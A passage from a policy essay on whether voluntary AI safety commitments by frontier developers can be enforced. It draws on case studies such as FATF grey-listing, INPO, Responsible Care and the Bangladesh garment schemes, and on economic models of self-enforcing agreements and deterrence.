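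The objection is therefore strong against section 5, which lets a company stay silent, and somewhat weaker against SB 53. It is much weaker against the EU's AI Act, because Meta was still bound by the Act's duties after refusing to sign the code. But minimum duties also have drawbacks. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that the additions OpenAI wants in California could burden smaller developers if eventually applied to them, though he thought the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). SB 53's revenue threshold already exempts small companies from its main duties, and California could keep that exemption while setting stricter requirements for the frameworks that large developers publish.

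## Have voluntary schemes in other fields found and punished breaches?

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so nobody can yet say how well it works. Voluntary schemes in other fields are much older, and researchers have measured what some of them achieved. Results differed greatly among five schemes covering money laundering, the conduct of multinational companies, nuclear plants, chemical plants and garment factories. The main garment agreement was a contract that its signatories could enforce, but it can be compared with a company-led alternative that operated in the same country at the same time.

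### Governments that grade one another

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments and the European Commission set up in 1989, writes the main international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its members promise to follow the standards and to let other members evaluate their compliance. Neither the standards nor the promises are legally binding. FATF's *Mandate* (2019) states that it is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations".

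*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes how the evaluations work. About five experts volunteered by other members usually spend ten working days in the country, then draft a report and discuss it with the government. At least 27 weeks after the visit, the report goes to the plenary of all members, which can change the ratings and the wording. Once the plenary adopts the report, the findings are FATF's own. FATF therefore has a body that ratifies its findings, much as the World Trade Organization does, even though FATF's standards are not law.

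The plenary decides by consensus. Members have still listed one another, including Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, but the consensus rule makes a powerful country hard to list. The members suspended Russia in February 2023 but have never agreed to blacklist it, despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are currently on the blacklist. Countries on the milder grey list have serious weaknesses but have promised to fix them under action plans with specific tasks and deadlines. When FATF reviewed Bolivia in June 2026, for example, the country still had to start supervising its estate agents, lawyers and accountants properly. On 30 October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco from the grey list after they had completed their plans and passed inspections. That left 20 countries and territories on the list.

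FATF does not punish the countries on its grey list. In its June update, *grey list* (2026), it did not ask banks to make extra checks on these countries, and it discouraged banks from cutting off whole classes of customers. Many banks still reduce their business with grey-listed countries, because extra checks are expensive and a bank that handles dirty money can get into serious trouble with its own supervisor, which enforces national law. According to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), American banks use the lists to assess risk, but their legal duties come from American statutes and regulations. The European Union usually adds grey-listed countries to its own list, which obliges its banks to make extra checks.

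### How much does a grey-listing cost?

In the best-known estimate, International Monetary Fund economists Kida and Paetzold (2021) found that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when a country is grey-listed (*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*). The figure covers foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans.

A country with weak financial controls often has other problems that would have deterred investors anyway. Kida and Paetzold therefore had to compare what happened to a listed country with what would have happened without the listing, given its credit rating, its exchange rate, American interest rates and much else. Including combinations, they had 2,842 variables to choose from, far too many for an ordinary regression.

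Kida and Paetzold used lasso, which fits an equation to the data while penalizing the size of every coefficient. The penalty reduces most coefficients to exactly zero, leaving only the most useful variables. They ran it once to find the variables that predict capital inflows and again to find those that predict grey-listing, then ran an ordinary regression of inflows on grey-listing and all the variables selected in either run. The second run matters because a variable that strongly predicts listing can distort the result even if it is only modestly related to inflows.

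GDP here is quarterly, so if a country produces $10 billion a quarter, an effect of 7.6 percent means $760 million less capital arrives in each quarter around the listing. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.6 to 10.5 percent.

This figure probably overstates the effect of the listing itself. Kida and Paetzold counted a country as grey-listed from three quarters before the announcement until three quarters after it, because investors often see a listing coming. But the longer window also captures other bad news from the same period. When they shortened it to one quarter on either side, the effect fell to 4.8 percent. Only 28 of the 81 countries in the main analysis had been grey-listed, and those episodes made up less than 1 percent of the data.

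Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, used data on 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the list, and found a fall of between 1.3 and 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at the date of publication. They attribute this to many banks' compliance software, which takes its country ratings from the official lists and changes them only when FATF publishes, even though investors may have expected the decision for months.

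Other researchers doubt that money is the main reason the lists work. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, had argued that banks and investors enforce FATF's recommendations by restricting capital, and found that bank inflows fell by about 15 percent. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do*, re-ran models that had supported this view. Lagarda and Verastegui cite later work by Case-Ruchala and Nance as evidence that the results depend on which countries a study includes and how it defines a listing. Several older studies found little or no effect.

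On balance, grey-listing seems to cost countries money, though perhaps much less than the IMF figure suggests. The cost is badly targeted because it falls on importers and families receiving money from abroad as well as on the officials who neglected the rules. It also outlasts the breach, since Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows returned after a country left the list. None of these estimates shows whether money laundering decreased.

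### Complaints against multinational companies

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has published guidelines for multinational companies since 1976. They cover human rights, labour, the environment and bribery. Companies have no legal duty to follow the guidelines, but the governments that support them, now about fifty, must each set up a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints against companies.

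Anyone with a legitimate interest can complain. If the complaint seems serious, the office offers to mediate. If mediation fails, the office publishes a statement, and some offices also decide whether the company broke the guidelines. The offices cannot make a company attend or hand over documents.

In December 2008 the campaign group Survival International complained to the British office about Vedanta Resources, a London-listed mining company. Vedanta planned to mine bauxite in the Niyamgiri hills in eastern India, which the Dongria Kondh people consider sacred. The company denied wrongdoing but did not produce evidence that it had consulted them. In September 2009 the office found that Vedanta had failed to consult the Dongria Kondh adequately and had not respected their rights. It said the company had to change its behaviour.

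This is a full finding of breach, because a government office named the company and identified a specific failure. In February 2010 the Church of England sold its shares in Vedanta, worth about £3.8 million, over the company's treatment of local communities. That was a small sum for a company of Vedanta's size, and Norway's state pension fund had already sold its shares in 2007, before the office issued its finding. Indian law did far more to stop the mine. The environment ministry refused permission in 2010, and in 2013 the Supreme Court let the local village councils vote on the project, which all twelve rejected.

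Governments can add some penalties of their own. In 2015 a Canadian mining company, China Gold International Resources, ignored a complaint about its mine in Tibet. The Canadian office said this refusal would count against the company if it asked for certain kinds of government help abroad. That matters to a company that depends on diplomats and export credit. However, Canada imposed the penalty for refusing to take part in the procedure, so a company could probably avoid it by taking part without changing its conduct.

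Most complaints achieve much less. *Remedy Remains Rare* (2015), a review by the campaign network OECD Watch of 250 complaints from communities and other groups, found that only about 14 percent had led to any measure of remedy. OECD Watch helps people bring complaints, so it is not neutral, and its figure does not count companies that behaved better because they feared a complaint. The record would still be weak after a generous allowance for both points. The offices can issue an authoritative finding, but usually nobody with power over the company has to act on it.

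### Asleep at Peach Bottom

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors, together with staff borrowed from other operators, visit each plant and rate it from 1, the best, to 5. The ratings are private. Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the institute relied heavily on pressure among chief executives, who learned of one another's ratings at an annual meeting. An accident at one plant could turn the public against every operator, so the executives had a strong reason to care about the worst performer.

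INPO's hardest test was Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. Its inspectors found declining performance there in December 1984. A year later they gave the plant the lowest rating, and the institute's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". In June 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, fined the company $200,000 after a series of operator errors. The company drew up improvement plans, and that autumn INPO raised the rating slightly, to 4.

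On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, records that operators had sometimes left the control room area unattended and at other times had been seen sleeping. INPO's inspectors had noticed the slack standards two years earlier but had not caught anyone asleep. Six General Electric engineers, whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to make its control room more professional, did catch operators sleeping. They told managers first, and when nothing changed, they told the NRC.

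The company at first blamed the scandal on the operators. Pate thought the cause was at headquarters, and he told a special committee of the company's board this in August 1987. He also wanted the records of the company's internal investigation. The chief operating officer, John Austin, resisted but eventually let an INPO manager read them. In interviews, staff described rubber-band fights, video games and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

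The 12-page letter Pate sent the committee on 11 January 1988 is a model of how to assign responsibility. He listed 31 events in chronological order, with supporting documents, and concluded that the company's executives had received ample warning. He noted that shift supervisors and the plant manager had lost their jobs, but that apparently nobody at headquarters had been held accountable. He directly blamed the chief executive's office for letting relations with one employee group deteriorate. He also asked the company to send copies to the NRC's leaders, the plant's co-owners and its insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited.

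Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January and wrote that it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). The company also had a new chief executive within months.

INPO contributed to this, but the regulator was mostly responsible. It closed Peach Bottom until April 1989, which cost the company money every month, and fined the company $1.25 million. In September 1987 the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, had already blamed sloppy management in front of the company's executives. A spokesman called it the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard Zech give, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). So the directors did not have to hear from INPO that the regulator was unhappy with their managers.

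The insurer's role is harder to judge. In 1984 it made access to INPO's reports a condition of insurance, so a bad rating reached a company that could charge more or refuse cover. Pate clearly thought the insurer should see his letter. But he mentioned no threat from the insurer in it, and nothing in Austin's reply suggests that the insurer had made one.

INPO sent the directors, who could dismiss the executives, a detailed judgment from people who knew how to run a nuclear plant. The timing suggests that this judgment hastened the executives' departure. Yet INPO had been giving similar warnings since 1984, and those warnings had led to plans and reorganizations while the plant was still running. Pate's letter seems to have had so much effect because the NRC had already closed the plant.

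Nobody has a good measure of INPO's overall effect on safety. Emergency shutdowns at American plants became much rarer in the 1980s and 1990s, but the NRC was also tightening its rules after Three Mile Island. Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members.

### A badge for chemical companies

The chemical industry also had to repair its reputation after a disaster. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made its members adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. For more than a decade, companies reported their own progress. The association did not require outside inspections, and it did not expel anyone for ignoring the codes.

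Not every chemical company belonged to the scheme, so researchers could compare members with non-members. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Between 1987 and 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that such schemes are hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because some companies will join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

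One objection is that members may have differed from non-members before they joined. Large companies with dirty plants and a bad reputation had more reason to join, and they might have improved slowly anyway. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to address this using data on 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect how much a given plant pollutes. If the factors are well chosen, this method can separate the effect of joining from the effect of what kind of company joins.

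Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the scheme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase put a member's plant roughly four years behind those similar plants. The reason is unclear, but membership may have reassured neighbours and officials, who then put less pressure on the company.

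The same two economists found a very different result for accidents, estimating in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) that membership reduced them by about 69 percent, or three a year for every 100 plants. The association had no more power to punish a company for an explosion than for a leak. But an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the harm from pollution mostly falls on other people. A code without sanctions may therefore help companies do what is already in their interest by describing how to do it. This explanation fits both results, though neither study proves it.

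Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some economists find that voluntary pollution programmes work well, while others find them useless or worse. The studies of Responsible Care are among the most negative.

A scheme that never expels anyone may also attract companies with poor records. They gain more from a badge than companies that everybody already trusts, and they can get it easily if it requires no real improvement. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, calls this adverse selection, a term economists borrowed from insurance, where the people most eager to buy a policy are often those most likely to claim.

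*Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), by Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash, compared Responsible Care with schemes run by American associations of paper makers, textile manufacturers and chemical distributors. Heavier polluters were more likely to join Responsible Care, but a credible threat of expulsion seemed to deter such companies from joining a scheme. The paper makers' association, for example, had expelled members that ignored its forestry code. The threat of expulsion can therefore discourage insincere promises, much as legal penalties might. However, four schemes are too few to rule out other explanations, and expulsion only hurts if membership is worth having. Nash points out elsewhere that companies can get many of the benefits of a trade association, such as its lobbying, without joining.

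The chemical industry eventually accepted much of this criticism. It made independent certification compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King wrote that a federal report had credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the scheme.

### Two schemes for Bangladesh's garment factories

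On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Western clothing brands had bought from factories like these for years, and many had paid for inspections that missed the danger. Within three months, the brands had formed two rival safety schemes.

Mostly European companies, including H&M and Inditex, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international trade union federations. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the agreement covered some 1,600 factories. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their reports. If a factory refused to make repairs, the brands had to stop buying from it. The brands also had other duties, such as making sure their suppliers could afford the repairs. If a brand failed in these duties, the unions could take it to arbitration, and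 a court in the brand's home country could enforce the decision.

Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It inspected factories, published results and made its members stop buying from suppliers that did not make repairs. But the companies ran it, and unions were not parties to it. Members had some binding duties to the organization, mainly to pay fees. Workers and their unions had no contract under which to complain if a brand delayed helping its suppliers.

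The Alliance and the Bangladesh Accord could both punish factories without their consent. By the time the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93 percent of the required repairs and that it had suspended 178 factories. The Accord, which covered more than twice as many factories, reported about 85 percent completion in spring 2018. These self-reported figures do not show that one scheme was better, because the factories and repairs differed.

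A randomized trial gives better evidence on the Alliance. Laura Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024) studied 84 of its factories. Bangladeshi law required them to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many had committees only on paper. The Alliance began to enforce the rule strictly in a randomly chosen group of factories and left the others until later. The first group complied more and did somewhat better on measures of safety, with no detectable loss of productivity or jobs. So a company-led scheme can enforce rules quite well against a supplier that needs its members' orders.

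Only the Bangladesh Accord gave outsiders a way to act against the brands. In 2016 the two union federations brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands had not made suppliers finish repairs by the deadlines and had not helped to make the repairs affordable. The brands argued that the arbitrators should not hear the cases, but the arbitrators rejected that argument in September 2017. Both brands then settled. In January 2018 one agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories.

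The arbitrators never ruled on whether either brand had broken its promise, and the brands' names are still secret, so even the strongest of these agreements produced no public finding of breach against a signatory. It did lead to a large payment, because the unions could credibly threaten to get a ruling and have a court enforce it. They could not have made that threat under the Alliance.

### What goes with a real sanction?

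| Scheme | Who finds the breach | Sanction | Who applies it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | Evaluators from other members; the plenary adopts the report | Public listing and lost capital | Banks and investors, partly because of national law | Inflows lower by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP (Lagarda and Verastegui) or 7.6 percent (Kida and Paetzold) |
| OECD guidelines | A government office | Published criticism | Any investor or official who chooses to act | Some remedy in about 14 percent of 250 complaints |
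| INPO | The institute's inspectors | A bad rating, pressure on the board, possibly dearer insurance | Other chief executives, directors and the insurer, with the NRC behind them | Unknown, as there are no non-members to compare |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The company itself | None in practice | Nobody | Pollution 15.9 percent higher, accidents about 69 percent lower |
| Bangladesh Accord | Engineers for factories, arbitrators for brands | Lost orders for factories, payments by brands | Brands against factories, courts against brands | About 85 percent of repairs done by spring 2018 |
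| Bangladesh Alliance | Inspectors working for the Alliance | Lost orders for factories | Brands | 93 percent of repairs done by the end of 2018; better safety committees in a trial |

FATF and the OECD's contact points both apply non-binding standards, and both can publish a finding against a named party. A bank that ignores FATF's grey list may have to explain itself to its supervisor, while an investor that ignores a contact point risks a little bad press at most. A finding seems to hurt when it reaches someone who controls something the offender needs, such as loans, insurance or orders, and who has their own reason to withhold it.

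The power to punish breaches has usually come from outside the scheme. Bank supervisors gave force to FATF's lists, the NRC backed INPO, and a binding contract let the unions get money from a brand. The Alliance's brands needed no regulator, but they were using their power over suppliers, which is much easier than punishing a competitor. The closest example of competitors punishing one another was the paper makers' association expelling members. King similarly argues in his article for the Tuck School that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that they need clear and impartial evaluation.

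Publicity seems to matter less than one might expect. Most people never hear of the OECD's public statements, while INPO's private ratings still reached the directors and the insurer. Precise requirements probably matter more. Inspectors can see whether a factory has installed fire doors, and FATF gives each country a list of tasks, so the offender knows how to end the sanction.

Five cases can support only limited conclusions. These are well known partly because something dramatic happened in them, and many other voluntary schemes must have faded away without anyone studying them. The useful features also tend to occur together. INPO had expert inspectors, a frightened industry, an insurer and a powerful regulator, so we can't tell which mattered most. Disasters do not always lead to strong schemes. Bhopal was far deadlier than Three Mile Island, but the American chemical industry responded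 with a code that it did not enforce.

If the accident figures from Responsible Care are right, a code without sanctions prevented many accidents. The five cases show that a voluntary text can lead to serious penalties, as FATF's has for years. They do not show how often this happens, or whether the same design would work on companies that are few, rich and much less dependent on anyone's loans or orders than a garment factory is.

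## Can rivals deter a breach when no court will act?

The clothing brands in Bangladesh could punish factories because the factories needed their orders, and FATF's lists hurt the countries on them partly because bank supervisors back the lists. AI developers have little comparable power over one another, and no court will enforce their joint promises. A developer might still keep its word if it expects to lose more from the others' reaction than it would gain by cheating.

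Economists call an agreement that holds without a court "self-enforcing". *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) defines it as one that lasts only as long as each party thinks it is better off continuing than stopping. The parties judge for themselves whether someone has broken the terms, and an injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement.

A fishmonger who supplies a restaurant every week, for example, has good reason to be honest. He could make an extra $100 by passing off stale fish once, but if the restaurant noticed and went elsewhere, he would lose $20 of profit every week from then on. He has less reason to be honest if he plans to retire next month or if the chef can't tell stale fish from fresh.

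### The condition for deterrence

The same reasoning gives a simple condition. A party keeps its promise if

g ≤ p × s × δ/(1 − δ)

Here g is the one-time gain from breaking the promise, s is what the party loses in each later period once the others respond, and p is the chance that they respond. The weight the party puts on the next period compared with this one is δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a dollar next year counts as 90 cents today and a dollar the year after as 81 cents. The weight is lower for a party that is impatient or doubts the relationship will last.

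Suppose g is 10, s is 2 and δ is 0.9. The future losses are worth 1.8, then 1.62, then 1.46 and so on, and they add up to 18, which is what the formula gives when p is 1. If rivals were certain to respond, the losses would therefore outweigh the gain of 10. If their response is uncertain, the expected loss is p times 18, so p must be at least 10/18, or about 0.56, to deter the breach.

Now suppose the party is an AI developer with four rivals, and their response hurts it only if at least three join. (Leaving out the chipmaker Nvidia, each developer that signed the Accord has four rivals among the signatories.) If each rival judges the evidence independently and joins with probability 0.6, the chance that at least three join is only about 0.48, even though each one is more likely than not to act. The expected loss is then 8.6, and the developer gains by breaking its promise. If a public finding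 of breach raises each rival's probability to 0.9, the chance that at least three join, p, rises to about 0.95, and the developer does better by keeping its promise.

| Situation | Chance of an effective response | Expected loss | Is a gain of 10 worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rival decides alone and joins with probability 0.6 | 0.48 | 8.6 | Yes |
| All four follow the same source, which persuades them with probability 0.6 | 0.60 | 10.8 | No, but only just |
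| A public finding raises each rival's probability to 0.9 | 0.95 | 17.1 | No |
| A public finding raises it to 0.9, but the response ends after five periods | 0.95 | 7.0 | Yes |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that rivals decide independently. If all four relied on the same evaluator, they would act together or not at all, and a probability of 0.6 would be just enough. A public finding can therefore help by getting rivals to act at the same time, even if it makes none of them more willing to act.

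The formula also assumes that the response never ends. A response that stopped after five periods would not deter the developer, even if it were certain to occur, because the losses would total only 7.4.

### Judges who could not make anyone pay

Medieval merchants had a similar problem. At the Champagne fairs in northern France, they often promised to deliver goods later, and a merchant who broke such a promise could be hundreds of miles away before anyone found out. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) modeled how a judge with no power to seize property could still keep traders honest.

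In the model, an honest trade earns each side 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner suffers a loss. If everyone knows how everyone else has behaved, honest trade can survive even when no two traders meet twice, because a cheat's next partner will punish him. A trader who fails to punish a cheat becomes a target himself. But if traders know nothing about the strangers they meet, all of them cheat.

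Keeping everyone informed about everyone else would be very expensive in a large community. The judge is a cheaper way to give traders what they need to know:

1. Before a trade, each trader can pay the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim can pay to bring a complaint, but only if he consulted the judge before the trade.
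4. The judge always discovers the truth and awards damages against a cheat.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay.
6. The judge records unpaid judgments and reveals them to anyone who asks.

A cheat pays damages because nobody will trade honestly with him until he does. The damages have to be large enough to wipe out the profit from cheating and to make a complaint worth bringing. But if they are too large, the cheat will give up trading rather than pay.

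Milgrom and colleagues give an example in which these limits can only just be met together. Cheating earns 7, honest trade earns 1, consulting the judge costs a third, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. An honest trader therefore makes two-thirds on each trade, and his future trade is worth 6. A judgment that costs the cheat 6 cancels his extra profit and is the most he would pay to keep trading. Half of the payment is lost in the transfer, so the victim receives 3, which exactly covers the cost of complaining.

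A corrupt judge might also threaten to report a false judgment against an honest trader unless he gets a bribe. In an extended version of the model, traders refuse to pay because anyone who pays once will face the same demand every time, and the judge then loses his fees without getting a bribe. This protection needs slightly better conditions than honest trade does. With the other numbers unchanged, it fails if cheating earns more than about 6.3. The model does not cover a judge who takes money to hide a real judgment, which Milgrom and colleagues thought would be harder to prevent.

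Historians dispute whether the fairs worked like this. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) argue in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts there. If they are right, the fairs are no evidence that private enforcement works in practice. The model still shows that it can work in principle if the judge can find out what happened.

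### Embargoes and those who break them

Merchants also had to worry about rulers, who could rob them or fail to protect them. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argued in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* that merchant guilds arose partly to solve this problem. Avner Greif gives a later version of their model in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

A city taxes many merchants and pays to protect them, but it can save money by leaving some unprotected. If only the victims stop coming, the city has little to fear once trade has grown to its most efficient size, because one merchant more or less makes no difference to the total. The same is true if each victim warns a few friends and they stay away too.

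The result changes if a guild can announce an embargo that every merchant follows. The guild might have only a 1 percent chance of noticing that the city has cheated 1 percent of the merchants, but if it does notice, the city loses all its trade. The city then behaves well as long as protecting a merchant costs no more than the future profit it expects from him. A very large sanction, s, makes up for a very small chance of detection, p.

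A merchant who ignores the embargo can weaken it. When almost every other merchant has left, the city badly wants his business, so it can offer him excellent terms and has good reason to honour them. Greif and his co-authors concluded that a guild might also need power over its own members.

The German towns seem to have learned this by experience. In 1280 German merchants left Bruges, in Flanders, because of repeated abuses, and most other foreign merchants left with them. They came back two years later with a new agreement. Bruges then respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards but went on mistreating the Germans, whose local association had no control over German merchants elsewhere.

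In 1284, German towns stopped selling food to Norway after Norwegians had plundered a German ship. Bremen's merchants refused to take part, and the other towns shut them out of the German trading associations abroad. By 1307, the Germans could organize an embargo of Bruges without outside help, and it worked. During another embargo, in 1358, Bruges offered Cologne special privileges to break it. Cologne refused because the towns had threatened to permanently exclude anyone who broke the embargo, and Bruges gave in two years later.

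These episodes fit the theory well, though a few embargoes can't show how much of the growth in trade was due to the guilds. Economists disagree about whether guilds needed to punish their own members. In *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, Harbord and von der Fehr (2011) argued that guilds had to be able to restrict their membership but did not need an internal system for enforcing embargoes.

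Developers that acted jointly against a rival would face the same temptation as Cologne, because customers, suppliers or governments might switch to whichever company stayed out of the response. Companies that never signed the commitment would also be free to take the business.

The German towns' later history also shows the risk of such alliances. Once their league, the Hansa, was strong enough to protect its members, it used that strength to crush competing merchants.

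### Agreeing on what counts as a wrong

Unlike the merchants in these models, AI companies do not all agree on what counts as cheating. For example, Google and its critics disagreed about whether an experimental release counted as "deploying" Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rivals that disagree about such things will not act together.

Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast published a model in 2012 that centres on disagreement about what counts as cheating. A seller deals separately with two buyers and sometimes has a chance to cut costs in a way that one of them would consider cheating. Each buyer has her own idea of what cheating is, which nobody else can work out. A boycott deters the seller only if both buyers take part for one period. Neither buyer cares what happens to the other.

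Hadfield and Weingast then add an institution that publicly classifies the seller's conduct as wrongful or acceptable but cannot punish anyone. If its rules are clear enough to make its decisions predictable, the buyers know when to boycott and the seller knows what to avoid.

To join a boycott, a buyer still has to give up a period's profit over a wrong done to someone else. She joins because, if she stayed out, the others would conclude that she no longer finds the rules worth supporting. They would then expect no more joint boycotts, and the seller could cheat both buyers freely.

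Suppose a buyer pays $70 for a delivery worth $100 to her, and without the threat of a boycott one delivery in ten would be worthless. She makes $20 a period on average, so a boycott costs her $20. Stopping all the cheating would be worth $10 a period to her, or $90 in total if δ is 0.9. If she is sure the other buyer will join, the boycott is worthwhile as long as the public rules cover at least 22 percent of what she considers cheating. If she has doubts, the rules have to match her views more closely.

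Hadfield and Weingast use this result to explain why legal systems tend to have public, general and stable rules, and a single authority that settles what they mean. Everyone needed to carry out the punishment must also expect the rules to protect them. An AI company that sells chips, for example, may see little benefit in boycotting a customer over a skipped safety test.

The model's most important assumption for AI is that everyone can see what the seller did, so the institution only decides whether the seller's actions were wrong. A body that interpreted the Seoul commitments could have decided whether an experimental release counts as deployment, but it would have needed access to Google's records to determine whether Google had run its tests first.

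The arrangement is also fragile because, in the simple version, a single failure to join a boycott ends it permanently. Hadfield and Weingast suspected that people might tolerate a few failures before giving up, but they did not prove it. They also did not explain how buyers would come to accept such an institution.

### Watching one another and starting small

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who shared fisheries, forests and irrigation canals, often without much help from a government. Many groups avoided the overuse and ruin that economists had expected. In 1990 Ostrom proposed eight principles that the lasting groups seemed to share.

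Two of the principles concern enforcement. The people who monitor the users are users themselves or answer to them, and penalties start very low and rise for repeat offenders. A third principle is that users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked the principles against 91 later studies, which included 77 detailed cases. For each principle, at least twice as many cases supported it as contradicted it. This is decent evidence that the principles are associated with success, but weaker evidence that they cause it, because a community that gets on well may find it easier both to monitor its members and to look after its forest.

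Ostrom and her colleagues never found a group that used the permanent punishment assumed in the deterrence condition. Groups have good reason to avoid it, since a farmer who takes water out of turn may have misread the schedule, and the others will need his help to repair the canal next spring. With a small fine, they show him that they noticed and still leave him a reason to behave.

Laboratory experiments suggest that how a group arrives at its penalties also matters. Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner had people draw repeatedly on a shared resource that became less productive when overused. In one version, participants could pay a fee to fine one another. They did this so often that fining cost the group more than it gained from the resulting restraint, and some fines looked like revenge. Groups that could talk first and chose to set up their own system of fines did much better, earning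 about 90 percent of the best possible return after paying the fines.

Talking helped even without fines, which is mildly encouraging for the regular meetings promised in the Accord. But participants learned after every round how much the group had taken in total, so they knew when someone had broken an agreement, though not who. AI developers often would not know that a breach had happened at all.

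### How frontier AI differs

The small number of frontier developers makes coordination easier, because five chief executives can meet in one room and quickly find out who will join a response. But each developer's participation also matters more than a single city's did in the Hansa, which could carry on without Bremen. If a response needs three of four rivals, two refusals are enough to stop it.

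Deterrence is also harder because much of a developer's conduct is hidden, and rivals can respond only to breaches that someone has detected. In the example, a public finding raised the chance of an effective response to 0.95. If outsiders discover only half of all breaches, the overall chance falls to 0.47 and deterrence fails again. They would have to discover about 59 percent for deterrence to work. That might be realistic for missed deadlines, but it seems optimistic for skipped tests of a model that the company uses only internally.

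The gain from a breach could also be much larger than a cloth merchant's. A developer might think that releasing first, or training without a pause, would put it permanently ahead. This would raise g and shrink the punishment, because a company that has already won doesn't need its rivals' cooperation, whereas Bruges always needed merchants the following year. Even with an overall p of 0.95, and without counting the value of winning, deterrence in the example fails if the developer sees more than about a 41 percent chance that the breach will put it beyond the reach of any response.

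How serious this is depends on how long AI companies will keep competing, which is disputed. If they compete for decades, with the lead changing hands every few months, they will have many chances to punish a company that breaks its commitments. But if one company could soon use AI to speed up its own research so much that nobody could catch up, the last chance to punish a breach may come soon. An executive's belief in this second scenario is enough to weaken deterrence, and rivals can't easily correct that belief because they may share it.

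Damages can compensate a merchant for bad cloth but not the victims of an engineered disease, so a response that begins after such harm is useful only as a warning to others. In the models, the threat works so well that nobody cheats. But real companies miscalculate, and a threat can't deter people who break a promise by mistake, sincerely believing that they ran the right tests.

Developers have some reason to be careful, since a disaster would hurt the company that caused it. But the company would suffer only a small part of the harm. The company might also argue, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause, that stopping alone would help nobody.

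The deterrence condition therefore seems most likely to hold for modest promises that outsiders can check, such as publishing a report on time, because breaking them brings little gain and is hard to hide. It is least likely to hold for the most important promise, which is to stop training a model that might decide the race.

### False accusations and the cost of punishing

A merchant who joined an embargo usually lost money, but an AI developer that helps punish a rival may gain customers. This makes developers more willing to punish breaches, which helps deterrence, but it also gives them a reason to accuse rivals that have done nothing wrong.

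False accusations hurt innocent companies and also weaken deterrence, because keeping a promise then gives less protection from punishment. Deterrence depends on the difference between a company's chance of being punished if it breaks its promise and its chance if it keeps it. In the example, if rivals punish 95 percent of breaches but also punish a company 40 percent of the time when it has kept its promise, the difference is 55 percentage points, just under the 56 needed to deter a breach.

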